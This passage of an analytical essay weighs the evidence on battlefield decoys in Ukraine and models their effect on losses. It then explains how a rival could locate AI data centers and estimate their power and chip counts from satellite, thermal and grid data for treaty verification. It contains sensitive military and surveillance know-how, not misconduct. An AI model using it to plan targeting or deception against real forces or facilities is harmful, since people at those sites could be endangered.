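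The officers argue that a decoy has already served its purpose by the time someone studies the footage and recognizes it. This is true if the purpose was to use up a missile or give the real unit time to leave, but a decoy meant to inflate the enemy's damage count can still fail at that point, because analysts who recognize it can remove the Patriot from their list of kills.

### Swapping a decoy for a launcher that has just fired

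A launcher reveals its position when it fires, and crews know that drones will look for it as it drives away. If the attacker loses sight of it, a decoy in a likely hiding place nearby can pass for it. The attacker has just seen a real launcher, so finding one a few kilometers away is no surprise.

Several outlets described this happening in August 2024. Russia claimed to have destroyed a Ukrainian M270, a tracked rocket launcher, after it fired in support of the Ukrainian advance into Russia's Kursk region. According to Kyiv Post, Russian forces lost track of the M270 as it drove off, and a drone crew then found what looked like the same launcher among trees near Chervona Dibrova, in Ukraine's Sumy region. The newspaper says this was an Inflatech decoy and that the Iskander-M ballistic missile that hit it cost $3 million.

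But the identification of the decoy traces to one Prague-based blogger, who posts as Praise the Steph. Army Recognition also relies on him, adding only that the drone footage apparently shows an inflatable rail above the cabin. TVP World's *Ukrainian soldiers outsmart Russia using inflatable decoys, reports blogger* qualifies the report with "if true".

Viktor Talanov, a decoy designer, gives the story some indirect support. Forces News reports that an M270 in a Russian strike video was an inflatable he designed. But Talanov has an interest in the claim, and this may have been a different strike, since Forces News describes a drone homing in on the launcher and doesn't mention an Iskander. The August case is a believable example of the method but remains unconfirmed, as does the Yugoslav official's 1999 claim that missile crews left mock-ups where they had just fired.

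### When nobody attacks the decoy

Metinvest's designers judge their decoys by whether they get hit. If one stays in view too long without drawing fire, they revise the design, RBC-Ukraine reports. This gives them quick feedback, but it can mislead them, because a decoy that is never hit may still have worked. Drone crews may have spent hours watching it, or may not have fired at a real gun nearby because they could not tell the two apart.

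A decoy producer who spoke anonymously to Ukrainska Pravda also warned that scattering decoys indiscriminately may provoke the Russians into more thorough reconnaissance, which would endanger the real equipment. As of early 2024, Ukraine had not carried out a plan to give each brigade a company responsible for camouflage.

### Counting the missiles

The best-known claim comes from the Washington Post, which reported in August 2022 that wooden HIMARS decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field. Russian drones found the decoys and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles. The Post's reporters reviewed photographs of the decoys and interviewed American and Ukrainian officials, so the decoys clearly existed, but the number of missiles came from one anonymous senior Ukrainian official. Ukrainska Pravda later repeated the figure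 but said it was reached in the first week, which the Post's article does not support.

The claim is plausible. Russia's defense minister had ordered his generals that July to make long-range artillery a priority, and the anonymous official said that Russian drone crews treated a launcher as a "VIP target". A cruise missile flying at roughly 800 kilometers per hour needs half an hour to cover 400 kilometers. A real HIMARS can leave within minutes of firing, so a Kalibr would more easily hit a decoy that stayed in place. Published prices for the missile run from $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would cost between $10 million and $65 million. American officials believed that Russia was running low on guided missiles, which would have made them hard to replace.

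Russia's own claims are consistent with this account but don't prove it. "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent," an American diplomat told the Post. The United States had sent 16, and the Pentagon said all were accounted for. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought decoys might well explain the excess, but Russian officials could also have counted misses as hits or invented results.

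The two American officers reason similarly about the Patriot. Russian officials claimed by May 2025 to have destroyed at least five systems, and later that year claimed as many as five more, though Ukraine had received only seven batteries. The officers regard this as proof that the decoys work. The claims were too high, since Ukraine still had Patriots, but the cause could be decoys, ordinary exaggeration, two reports of the same strike, or the practice of calling a single launcher a "system". In Kosovo, duplicate reports alone were enough to inflate the count.

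Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of Ukraine's air force, published Russian drone footage and said that Iskander-M missiles had hit decoy Patriots and aircraft on 3 and 6 July 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force commander posts video of Russians destroying decoy versions* (2024). Russia claimed that one Iskander had destroyed two Patriot launchers and a radar near the port of Yuzhne. Oleshchuk had an interest in denying this. He conceded that neither side speaks publicly about its losses and called his post an exception, so his examples are weak evidence of how often missiles hit decoys. Business Insider quotes his promise that "more models will be delivered".

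The claims about the HIMARS decoys, the July strikes and the M270 add up to at least 13 missiles used on decoys, out of the thousands Russia fired at Ukraine over the same period. Most strikes on decoys presumably never became public, so the true number could be much higher.

### The nearest thing to a false alarm rate

Metinvest offers the only figure that compares decoys struck with decoys supplied. The head of its workshop told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that Russian forces had hit about half of the 250 decoys it had delivered. If the Russians mistook every decoy they hit for a real weapon, the false alarm rate would be at least 50%, since they may also have been fooled by some decoys that they did not attack.

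There are several reasons to distrust that number. The workshop does not see the front and relies on soldiers' reports. Some of the hits may have come from shelling aimed at the general area, and some drone crews may have attacked objects they already suspected were fakes. The company's claims also vary. Bell, Tarasova and Bairin's *True to life but without the price tag* reported the company's boast to CNN in September 2023 that Russia had targeted hundreds of decoys almost as soon as soldiers deployed them. That would be most or all of the 250, which doesn't fit the workshop head's estimate a few weeks later.

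There is better evidence that some of the decoys look realistic. In March 2024, after Ukrainian troops withdrew from Avdiivka, pro-war Russian channels reported that a fake Sentinel radar had been captured and said it was hard to recognize as a dummy even on the ground. They had no reason to flatter a Ukrainian product, and they assumed it came from the West. But they were describing a single decoy, and their remark doesn't show that it drew fire.

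The anonymous producer quoted by Ukrainska Pravda also said that military experts believe proper use of decoys can cut equipment losses by 30–50%, but named no expert or study. The producer argued that every dummy Patriot Russia destroys spares a real one, which is true only if the missile would otherwise have hit a real one. None of the Ukrainian figures comes from an independent count of strikes on decoys. A count based on published videos would also be unreliable, because each side chooses what to publish and an attacker who recognizes a decoy before striking it usually has no strike video to release.

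### Decoy aircraft at airfields

Airfields offer better evidence because attackers publish video and commercial satellites photograph the results, so analysts don't have to rely on Ukraine's claims. In late 2023 a Lancet, a Russian attack drone that can circle before it dives, struck what looked like a Ukrainian Su-25 attack jet at the Dolgintsevo air base. Cenciotti (2023), in *Watch This*, judged it a decoy partly because its landing gear was too thin, but considered it very well made.

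The decoy absorbed one drone, but the same base, 45 miles (about 70 kilometers) from the front, was still losing aircraft. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* reports that Lancets or similar weapons had recently hit a MiG-29 and apparently a real Su-25 there.

In January 2026, a drone from Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, flew about 200 kilometers to the Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine and hit a full-sized copy of an F-16 fighter. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) reports that some Russians cheered at first. Independent analysts identified the aircraft as a decoy, and SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* reports that Rubicon confirmed it. That makes this the best-supported strike on a Ukrainian decoy. It isn't clear when the unit found out, and if the crew recognized the decoy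 before the drone hit it, the strike is weak evidence of deception.

Some of Russia's decoys were outlines of jets painted on its airfields, which were visible in satellite images. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian troops paint decoy planes on airfields* describes a painted Tu-95 bomber at the Engels base with tires painted on its wings, like the ones Russian crews laid on real aircraft. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist, suggested in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024) that the outlines were probably meant for drones with simple cameras that recognize the shape of an aircraft. A person would be harder to fool because a flat outline casts no shadow.

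In June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia attacked bombers at four air bases. Africk studied satellite images of the bases in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft*. Russian crews had placed flat decoys at several of them, some covered with debris to make them more visible to radar satellites, and had laid tires on real aircraft. Janes identified 22 damaged or destroyed aircraft, and Africk concludes that the decoys failed to draw the drones away. A few drones could have hit decoys without anyone reporting it, but the losses show that the decoys did not protect the fleet, much of which stood in the open.

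Ukraine's published video also shows drones attacking two A-50 radar aircraft that had parts missing and could not fly. Nothing suggests that the Russians left them as bait, but they drew attacks as decoys would, and they had the correct size, metal and shadow. The two American officers recommend using broken equipment for Patriot decoys, which would copy those signatures far better than paint.

### How cheap drones change the bargain

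The drones that can watch a suspected launcher in enemy territory for hours are often cheap ones with poor video. They can show that the launcher hasn't moved all day but may not show that its missiles are wooden. Decoy crews therefore have to put more effort into making a decoy behave like a real launcher than into fine detail, which fits the emphasis on moving equipment around and attending to it after a strike.

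Attack drones are also cheaper to waste than missiles. A plywood howitzer that costs a few thousand dollars is well worth its price if it attracts an Iskander missile, but a small attack drone may cost less than the howitzer. Russia can afford to launch many drones that it doesn't expect to hit anything. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, quotes an air force spokesman who estimated that half of the drones Russia launched at night were decoys meant to exhaust Ukrainian air defenses. An attacker with that many drones can strike a suspected launcher without first confirming that it's real.

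Drones' longer range, however, means there are now many more places where a decoy might absorb an attack. A few years ago, an aircraft parked 200 kilometers behind the front was at little risk from drones, but Rubicon's attack at Kanatove shows that this has changed. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, in El Español's account of the Telegraph investigation, also argues that the spread of unmanned systems has made decoys more important. Cheap drones therefore seem to increase the need for decoys while reducing what the defender gains from each hit on one.

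Drones that choose targets with machine vision could change this again, because a person may not check the target before the strike. Since May 2026, Ukrainian forces have stepped up attacks on Russian trucks and fuel tankers along the R-280 highway to Crimea. Russian military bloggers say that some of the drones are American Hornet-2s, which can identify targets on their own. Russia sent pickup trucks with machine guns to shoot the drones down, with limited success.

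By November 2026, Russian troops were reportedly also setting up decoys of these patrols. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes photographs of pickups carrying uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns, and a Ukrainian monitoring channel reported more mannequins in roadside dugouts. The reports come from such channels via The Moscow Times, and UNN notes that there are no reliable data on whether the tactic works.

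The mannequins might draw drones that would otherwise hit a fuel tanker, or persuade Ukrainian crews that a stretch of road is well defended. They would be less convincing through a drone's thermal camera, since an unheated mannequin gives off no body heat.

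## Working out whether decoys pay

The reports from Ukraine give the number of missiles that hit decoys. The number of launchers that survived as a result is harder to find, because it depends on what the attacker would have hit otherwise. A small model with invented numbers can compare launcher losses with and without decoys and show which quantities a planner would have to measure.

### Expected losses

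Suppose a defender has *N* real targets and *D* decoys. The attacker examines them all and flags a share *t* of the real targets and a share *f* of the decoys, so *f* is the false alarm rate. The attacker then fires *W* weapons, one at each flagged object, and picks objects at random if there are too few weapons to go round. Each weapon has a chance *p* of destroying the object. As long as *W* is no larger than the number of flagged objects,

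expected real losses = pW × tN / (tN + fD)

The fraction is the share of aim points that are real. Hershaft derived essentially the same formula in *Effectiveness of Imperfect Decoys* (1965), written at the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy.

Take 10 launchers, 30 decoys and 10 weapons, with *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.9.

| Decoys | Objects flagged | Share that are real | Launchers lost |
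|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100% | 7.2 |
| Poor (*f* = 0.05) | 10.5 | 86% | 6.9 |
| Fair (*f* = 0.3) | 18 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Exactly like the real thing (*f* = 0.9) | 36 | 25% | 2.0 |

Without decoys, the attacker flags nine launchers, fires nine weapons and has one weapon left. Thirty perfect decoys save 5.2 launchers, and thirty poor ones save about a third of a launcher. The formula uses averages, so it slightly overstates the losses with poor decoys, because the attacker sometimes flags fewer than ten objects. Correcting for this lowers those losses from 6.9 launchers to 6.7.

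Concealment reduces losses by lowering *t*. If the defender has no decoys but hides the launchers well enough to cut *t* from 0.9 to 0.5, losses fall to 4.0, the same as with 30 fair decoys. Combining that concealment with the 30 decoys reduces losses to 2.9.

Hershaft's model also counts the real targets that the attacker dismisses as fakes. In missile defense, Wilkening represents the trade-off between the two errors as a threshold on some measured signature. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers *f* from 0.3 to 0.1 but also lowers *t* from 0.9 to 0.6. The attacker now flags six launchers and three decoys, and nine weapons destroy 4.8 launchers, more than the 4.0 that ten weapons destroyed under the looser threshold. With 18 weapons, however, the looser threshold lets the attacker destroy 7.2 launchers using one weapon per object, compared with 5.8 under the stricter threshold using two per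 object. An attacker facing decoys therefore benefits from a stricter threshold when weapons are scarce, but can use a looser one when they are plentiful.

### When the attacker can hit everything

An attacker with 36 weapons can fire at all 36 objects flagged in the perfect-decoy case. Losses then return to 7.2, the same as with no decoys, but the attacker has to use 27 more weapons. Adding decoys reduces losses only if there are enough of them to exhaust the weapons again.

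This slightly undersells them, because an attacker who has 36 weapons and faces no decoys could fire four at each launcher. Hershaft covers this case with a second formula:

expected real losses = tN × [1 − (1 − p)^w]

Here *w* is the number of weapons per flagged object. Four weapons per launcher would destroy practically all nine flagged launchers, so the perfect decoys still save 1.8 launchers. With 72 weapons, they save less than 0.4. The tenth launcher survives in every case because the attacker never flagged it.

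The second formula assumes that the attacker fires all the weapons without looking at the results. A drone crew that checks after each hit can stop once the launcher is burning and use the remaining weapons elsewhere.

### Where the false alarm rate comes from

An attacker may flag only objects that pass several independent checks. A decoy's chance of passing them all is the product of its chances of passing each one. If it passes a camera check 80% of the time, a thermal check 70% and a radar check 20%, it passes all three 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 11% of the time. With *f* at 0.11 and *t* still at 0.9, the attacker in the example destroys 5.8 launchers.

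The builder gains most by improving the decoy's weakest signature. Raising the radar figure from 20% to 40% doubles *f* to 22% and cuts losses to 4.6 launchers. Making the decoy look perfect on camera would raise *f* only to 14% and leave losses at about 5.5 launchers.

The checks are not independent when one cause affects several of them. Fog, for example, can blur both the camera image and the thermal image. If every decoy that passes the radar check, the hardest of the three, also passes the other two, the chance of passing all three is 20%, the same as for radar alone. The chance could also be close to zero if the metal frame that helps a decoy pass the radar check makes its heat pattern unrealistic.

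Decoys can also fail together, which matters more. Hershaft assumes that the attacker judges each object independently and that the probabilities never change. But decoys from one factory share the same flaws, and an attacker who has examined one may recognize them all. Suppose *f* is 0.05 if the attacker knows the flaw and 0.9 if not, with an even chance of each. Putting the average, 0.475, into the formula gives losses of 3.1 launchers. The true expectation is about 4.4, halfway between 6.9 if the attacker knows the flaw and 2.0 if not. Using several designs would protect the defender from the worst case but raise the price per decoy.

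Missile defense tests show how much such knowledge matters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys and Discrimination In Test IFT-8* (2002) criticizes an American test in which extra decoy balloons made the interceptor's task no harder, because the testers had already given the defense detailed information about how every object would look.

### Checking the model against trials

The model assumes that the attacker fires only at objects that look real, but American tank crews didn't do that when the US Army tested decoys at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, in 1993. A platoon of M1 tanks defended against a larger force, with decoys in some battles and without them in others. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's analysis for the Army, found that the crews fired a large share of their shots at decoys and other false targets, whether or not they could tell these from real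 ones.

BRTRC therefore calculated the chance of firing separately for objects that a crew judged to be real, fake or unknown. In the loss formula, *f* must then be the share of decoys that the attacker fires at. Suppose crews judge 30% of decoys to be real and fire at 90% of those, judge 20% to be unknown and fire at 50% of those, and judge 50% to be fake and fire at 20% of those. They fire at 47% of the decoys, although they judged only 30% to be real. These numbers are invented because the real ones are in a classified annex.

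BRTRC reports that in combat models, decoys improved the loss exchange ratio (enemy losses divided by own losses) by 20–50%. Its own simulation came within about 5% of the results of a trial, but it took its probabilities from that trial, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Evidence from tank crews under fire is also a poor guide to air strikes.

The Janus simulations that Hémez described give another estimate. Their figures are in Blanks (1994), *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, a thesis by an American tank officer. The defenders lost an average of 16.4 tanks without decoys and 13.4 with 28 decoys, one for each tank. The enemy fired almost the same number of shots in both cases, 62.8 and 63.4. If the decoys saved tanks only by drawing some of those shots, the loss formula implies that each decoy drew a little under a quarter as much fire as each tank, and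 that losses would have halved if each had drawn as much as a tank.

Other sources' claims can also be worked backwards to find how much fire each decoy must draw. The anonymous producer told Ukrainska Pravda that decoys can cut equipment losses by 30–50%, which is quite possible. With one decoy per real weapon, each decoy would have to draw between 43% and 100% as much fire as the weapon it copies. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* cites a Chinese analysis in which one decoy per target raises survivability by 40%, and three per target raise the enemy's use of munitions by 70%. If the first figure means 40% fewer losses, each decoy draws two-thirds as much fire as a real target. The second figure implies less than a quarter as much, if the attacker hits everything flagged as a target. The two figures can't both describe the same decoys facing the same attacker, though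 they may come from different situations.

### A cheap decoy for a costly missile

The usual argument for decoys is that they cost less than the missiles used against them. A wooden decoy launcher costs a few thousand dollars and the missile that destroys it costs a million or more, so the defender wins the exchange.

In the first version of the example, where the attacker has ten weapons, this comparison hardly matters because decoys make the attacker fire only one more weapon, ten instead of nine. The defender's gain is the launchers that survive. In the second version, where the attacker can hit everything once, the defender loses the launchers anyway, and the gain is the 27 extra weapons the attacker fires. Most real cases probably lie between the two. But adding the price of a wasted missile to the value of the launcher it would have destroyed counts the same missile twice.

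Both gains depend on what the attacker would have done without the decoys. If concealment is so good that the attacker finds only one launcher in ten, losses without decoys are 0.8, and no number of decoys can save more than that. The decoys may still draw many missiles, so counting only the missiles would make them look like a great success, even though nearly all the launchers would have survived without them.

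The value of the spared launcher can also differ from its purchase price. An air defense radar that a country can't replace for two years is worth more than it cost because of what it protects in the meantime, while a tank that stays hidden throughout the war and does nothing is worth less.

Price is also a poor measure of the attacker's loss. Wasting a missile matters little to an attacker with a full stockpile, but a lot to one whose factories make only a few a month. Over Kosovo, where NATO had bombs to spare, losing an hour of search time on a clear day probably hurt it more than wasting a bomb.

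The loss formula leaves out time, so a decoy that the attacker always recognizes (*f* = 0) has no effect in it. Gaver and Jacobs (1997), in *Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys*, model a force that divides its attention among everything it sees, so each decoy takes up time even if nobody shoots at it. Their denominator is *N* + *D* instead of *tN* + *fD*. With 10 launchers, 30 decoys and *t* = 0.9, only 9/40, or 22.5%, of the attacker's effort goes into attacking launchers, even if it never attacks a decoy. Counting each decoy the same as a launcher is rather generous to decoys, because dismissing an obvious fake surely takes less time than attacking a launcher.

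Gaver and Jacobs also calculate the outcome of a gun battle between equally good shots. The defenders have 100 fighters mixed with 50 civilians, and the attackers never mistake a civilian for a fighter. The first side to lose 15% of its force loses the battle. The fight would be even with 100 attackers if there were no civilians, but with the civilians present, the attackers lose with 120 fighters and win with 130. If they recognize only 80% of the defending fighters, they need about 140.

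### Crews, transport and upkeep

The price of a decoy also leaves out much of the cost of using it. In the late 1980s the US Army bought flat canvas copies of the M1 tank, each with a heater. The Washington Post reported at the time that a copy cost about $3,500, against $3 million for the tank. Blanks puts the whole investment at about $7.5 million for roughly 1,200 decoys, or about $6,250 each.

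That is still very cheap, but the units had other objections. Two soldiers could put up a decoy in under five minutes and take it down in ten, and its generator ran for eight hours on a tank of fuel. Thirty decoys would therefore take up to 5 soldier-hours to set up and 10 to pack, plus 90 refuelings a day if the heaters ran constantly. The Army had told the manufacturer informally that commanders would not want a decoy that didn't fit on a tank's storage rack. A later three-dimensional version weighed more than 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), one reason the Army was unlikely to buy it.

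Blanks received a set of the flat decoys as a company commander in Germany. Most of his fellow commanders left theirs sealed in the supply room so that nothing would go missing. He took seven to an exercise and placed them on a flank that he lacked the tanks to cover. At night the attackers fired and maneuvered against the decoys, exposing their own sides to a real platoon. The platoon destroyed most of the leading armor, though only one of its tanks survived. This is one officer's account of his own success, but it shows a benefit that the loss formula can't include, because the decoys changed where the attackers went as well as what they shot at.

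### How many decoys to buy

Hershaft extends his model to ask for the cheapest mix of real targets and decoys that leaves an expected *S* real targets alive. If a decoy costs a fraction *c* of a real target, and the attacker flags every real target, the best number of decoys per real target is

D/N = [√(pW(f − c) / (cS)) − 1] / f

Say the defender wants ten tanks to survive an attack by ten weapons, each with *p* = 0.8. Without decoys this takes 18 tanks, because the attack destroys eight. With fair decoys (*f* = 0.3) at $6,250 each and tanks at $3 million, *c* is about 0.002, and the formula gives 32 decoys per tank. The defender would then need fewer than 11 tanks and nearly 350 decoys, and would spend about a third less.

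If crews, trucks, fuel and the risk to soldiers raise the true cost of a decoy to a tenth of the cost of a tank, the best ratio falls to 0.9 decoys per tank and the saving shrinks to about 1%. Whether these decoys pay therefore depends mostly on costs that the purchase price leaves out.

Lü, Yang and Yang (2008), in *Decoy's Operational Jamming Effect*, measure the benefit of decoys as the value of the targets they save divided by the combined cost of all targets and decoys. The best ratio of decoys to targets is then √(t/(cf)), where t is the share of real targets the attacker finds, f is the share of decoys that fool the attacker, and c is the cost of a decoy as a fraction of the cost of a target. In their example, the attacker finds half the real targets and is fooled by every decoy, and a decoy costs 0.5% of a target, so the best ratio is ten. By their formula, though, three decoys per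 target already give 93% of the maximum benefit, and a planner short of crews could reasonably stop there.

Both calculations treat *f* as fixed. Lü and colleagues state that they assume a decoy's price has no effect on how convincing it is, which is very unlikely. In practice, *f* would probably also fall as the number of decoys grows, but neither model includes this.

A second series of Janus runs in Blanks' thesis, the one in which four decoys per tank backfired, suggests how quickly this can happen. The defenders lost an average of 23.0 tanks with one decoy per tank, 22.8 with one and a half, and 30.0 with four. (Blanks gives the two companies only 28 tanks, so this series must have used a larger force or counted losses differently.) If each decoy had kept drawing a little under a quarter as much fire as a tank, increasing the decoys from one per tank to four should have cut tank losses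 per enemy shot by more than a third. Losses per shot fell by only 5%, and the enemy fired 37% more shots.

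## What an AI data center reveals to a rival

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips for training and running AI models. Unlike a rocket launcher, it can't be moved, and it can be enormous. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and cover more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

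A rival government might watch AI data centers to check that a country is keeping to an agreement that limits AI development. Most research on detecting these sites is intended for that use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) adds that deterring a rival's AI project depends on being able to locate its chips. In either case the observer wants to know, in increasing order of difficulty, where the site is, how much power it uses, how many chips it holds and what they are computing.

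### Buildings under construction

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs the most detailed public effort to find and measure AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually learn a site's rough location from news reports, company announcements or permits, then search satellite images of the area. They look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there. They identified the buildings on it by matching them to an Amazon site in Indiana.

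Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, with pixels 10 meters across, show when builders clear the land and put up the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends a resolution of at least 50 centimeters for identifying equipment. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 centimeters.

These images can expose false claims. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

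Construction is also the only time a satellite can see inside. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of computer racks will stand. Afterwards little changes except the cars in the parking lot, so the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. It also doubts that such images can reliably find large data centers at unknown locations.

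A rival has plenty of time to study a data center while it is being built. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first land clearing at that Nebraska site to November 2021 and the opening of the first building to April 2024. The opening date is inferred from the roof, which had been complete for six months by then, and the surrounding equipment, which had looked finished for five. An error of a few months would matter little to an observer who has had more than two years to study the site.

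### From cooling fans to chips

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team focuses on cooling because it is a useful clue to power consumption, which is often unknown. The team first estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove, using its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate relies on manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. The next step gives the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment uses:

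IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, the team multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A further formula gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

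These last two overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment on the site.

An observer who counts 40 chillers, each able to remove 3 MW of heat, and assumes a cooling overhead of 1.2 would estimate the site's IT power at 100 MW. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 0.7 kW by itself, but Teague and colleagues put the total at about 150 MW for 100,000 chips, or 1.5 kW each. At that rate, if the site uses H100s, it would hold about 67,000 of them.

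Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the example, that means between 71 and 140 MW, or 48,000 to 93,000 chips. Errors could be larger, since manufacturers' specifications allow the real cooling capacity to be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch had another estimate, the model's figure was 77–118% of it. But Epoch had tuned the model using some of the same reference data, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be.

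In the two cases where the team learned the actual cooling capacity, the model's estimate matched it almost perfectly. One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. This confirms only the first step, estimating cooling capacity from the towers. Epoch AI's page on the site lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. If both figures describe the same building, more than half of its cooling capacity is spare or serves something else, and an observer who relied on the towers alone would have overestimated the IT power by more than a factor of two.

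Misidentifying the equipment can cause an even larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Additional sources help catch such mistakes. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

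Even an exact power figure leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's theoretical peak performance. Its figures for Omaha show how much the difference between chips matters. The last column comes from subtracting each total from the next.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
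|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The third building uses the same power as the first but adds 2.8 times as much computing capacity. Guessing the wrong generation of chips would therefore cause a larger error than the cooling model usually does. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips are inside, so it normally infers them from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. It can also be unclear who uses a data center. The Omaha page lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user.

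As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30–79%), up from 15% in November 2025. The increase shows how much a small team can find using mostly public sources. Most of the sites are in the United States, though, where companies announce their projects and many local governments put permits online.

### Heat

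Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store hardly any energy, so the current ends up warming them. Fans and pumps move air and water, but friction soon turns that motion into heat too. A tiny amount of energy leaves as light in optical fibers. A site that draws 100 MW therefore has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat while it runs.

Measuring that heat from orbit is difficult because a thermal camera records how warm surfaces appear, while most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Evaporating a liter of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 100 MW by evaporation alone would evaporate about 40 liters every second. Its cooling towers might be only slightly warmer than their surroundings.

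The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company. Its HotSat-1 satellite, which worked from June to December 2023, had a resolution of up to 3.5 meters by day and night, according to ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1*. That figure applies when the satellite points straight down; at an angle of 45 degrees, the pixels are 6.8 meters across, according to UP42's *HotSat-1, 2023 archive*. The American Landsat satellites have a resolution of around 100 meters, according to SatVu's *High fidelity thermal intelligence from space*. A small data center with a floor area of 2,000 square meters would fill a fifth of one Landsat pixel but about 160 of HotSat-1's best pixels, enough to distinguish the cooling equipment from the roof.

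SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where rows of computers perform calculations to earn cryptocurrency. SatVu says that heat from the chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The claim is plausible at this resolution, but the company sells the images and gives no estimate of the site's power or of the error. It also said the image showed "near-real-time activity", but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the satellite most likely took it in 2023.

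A replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026, and UP42's *SatVu* includes an image it took of a data center in Abilene. The new data give surface brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter of heat would look equally bright, whereas the product described in SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* only ranked an image's pixels from coldest to warmest. Temperatures make it easier to compare images from different days, but converting them into megawatts would still require knowing the wind, the air temperature, the surface materials and the type of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal monitoring of data centers to future research.

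Thermal images can therefore help show whether a site is running, and perhaps which halls are in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones for this. But a satellite takes only snapshots, every day or two at best in HotSat-1's case, and clouds can block its view. A rival also cannot tell from the heat what the chips are computing, because they turn electricity into heat in the same way whether they are training a model, answering users' questions or mining bitcoin.

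### Electricity

Power equipment is easier to see than heat, and some of it has a known capacity. In 2024, the local utility published a satellite image of Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, marking an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for xAI. But a substation's capacity is only an upper limit on the power it delivers, and the substation may also serve other customers nearby. In China and the United Arab Emirates, substations are often inside buildings, where satellites can't see them.

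On-site power plants are also easy to see. Colossus had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. Backup generators are also visible, and in the United States they normally need an air quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Operators used to install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity was a reasonable guide to peak power. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest AI data centers.

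A rival with access to the grid operator's records could measure a site's electricity use directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining such data by espionage and converting the energy into an approximate amount of computing, but expects this to catch only large violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests looking for a high load that hardly varies between day and night. Paper mills, smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines also use power this way. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated 10,275 MW between them. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in the grid's records, though its turbines and fuel supply might reveal it.

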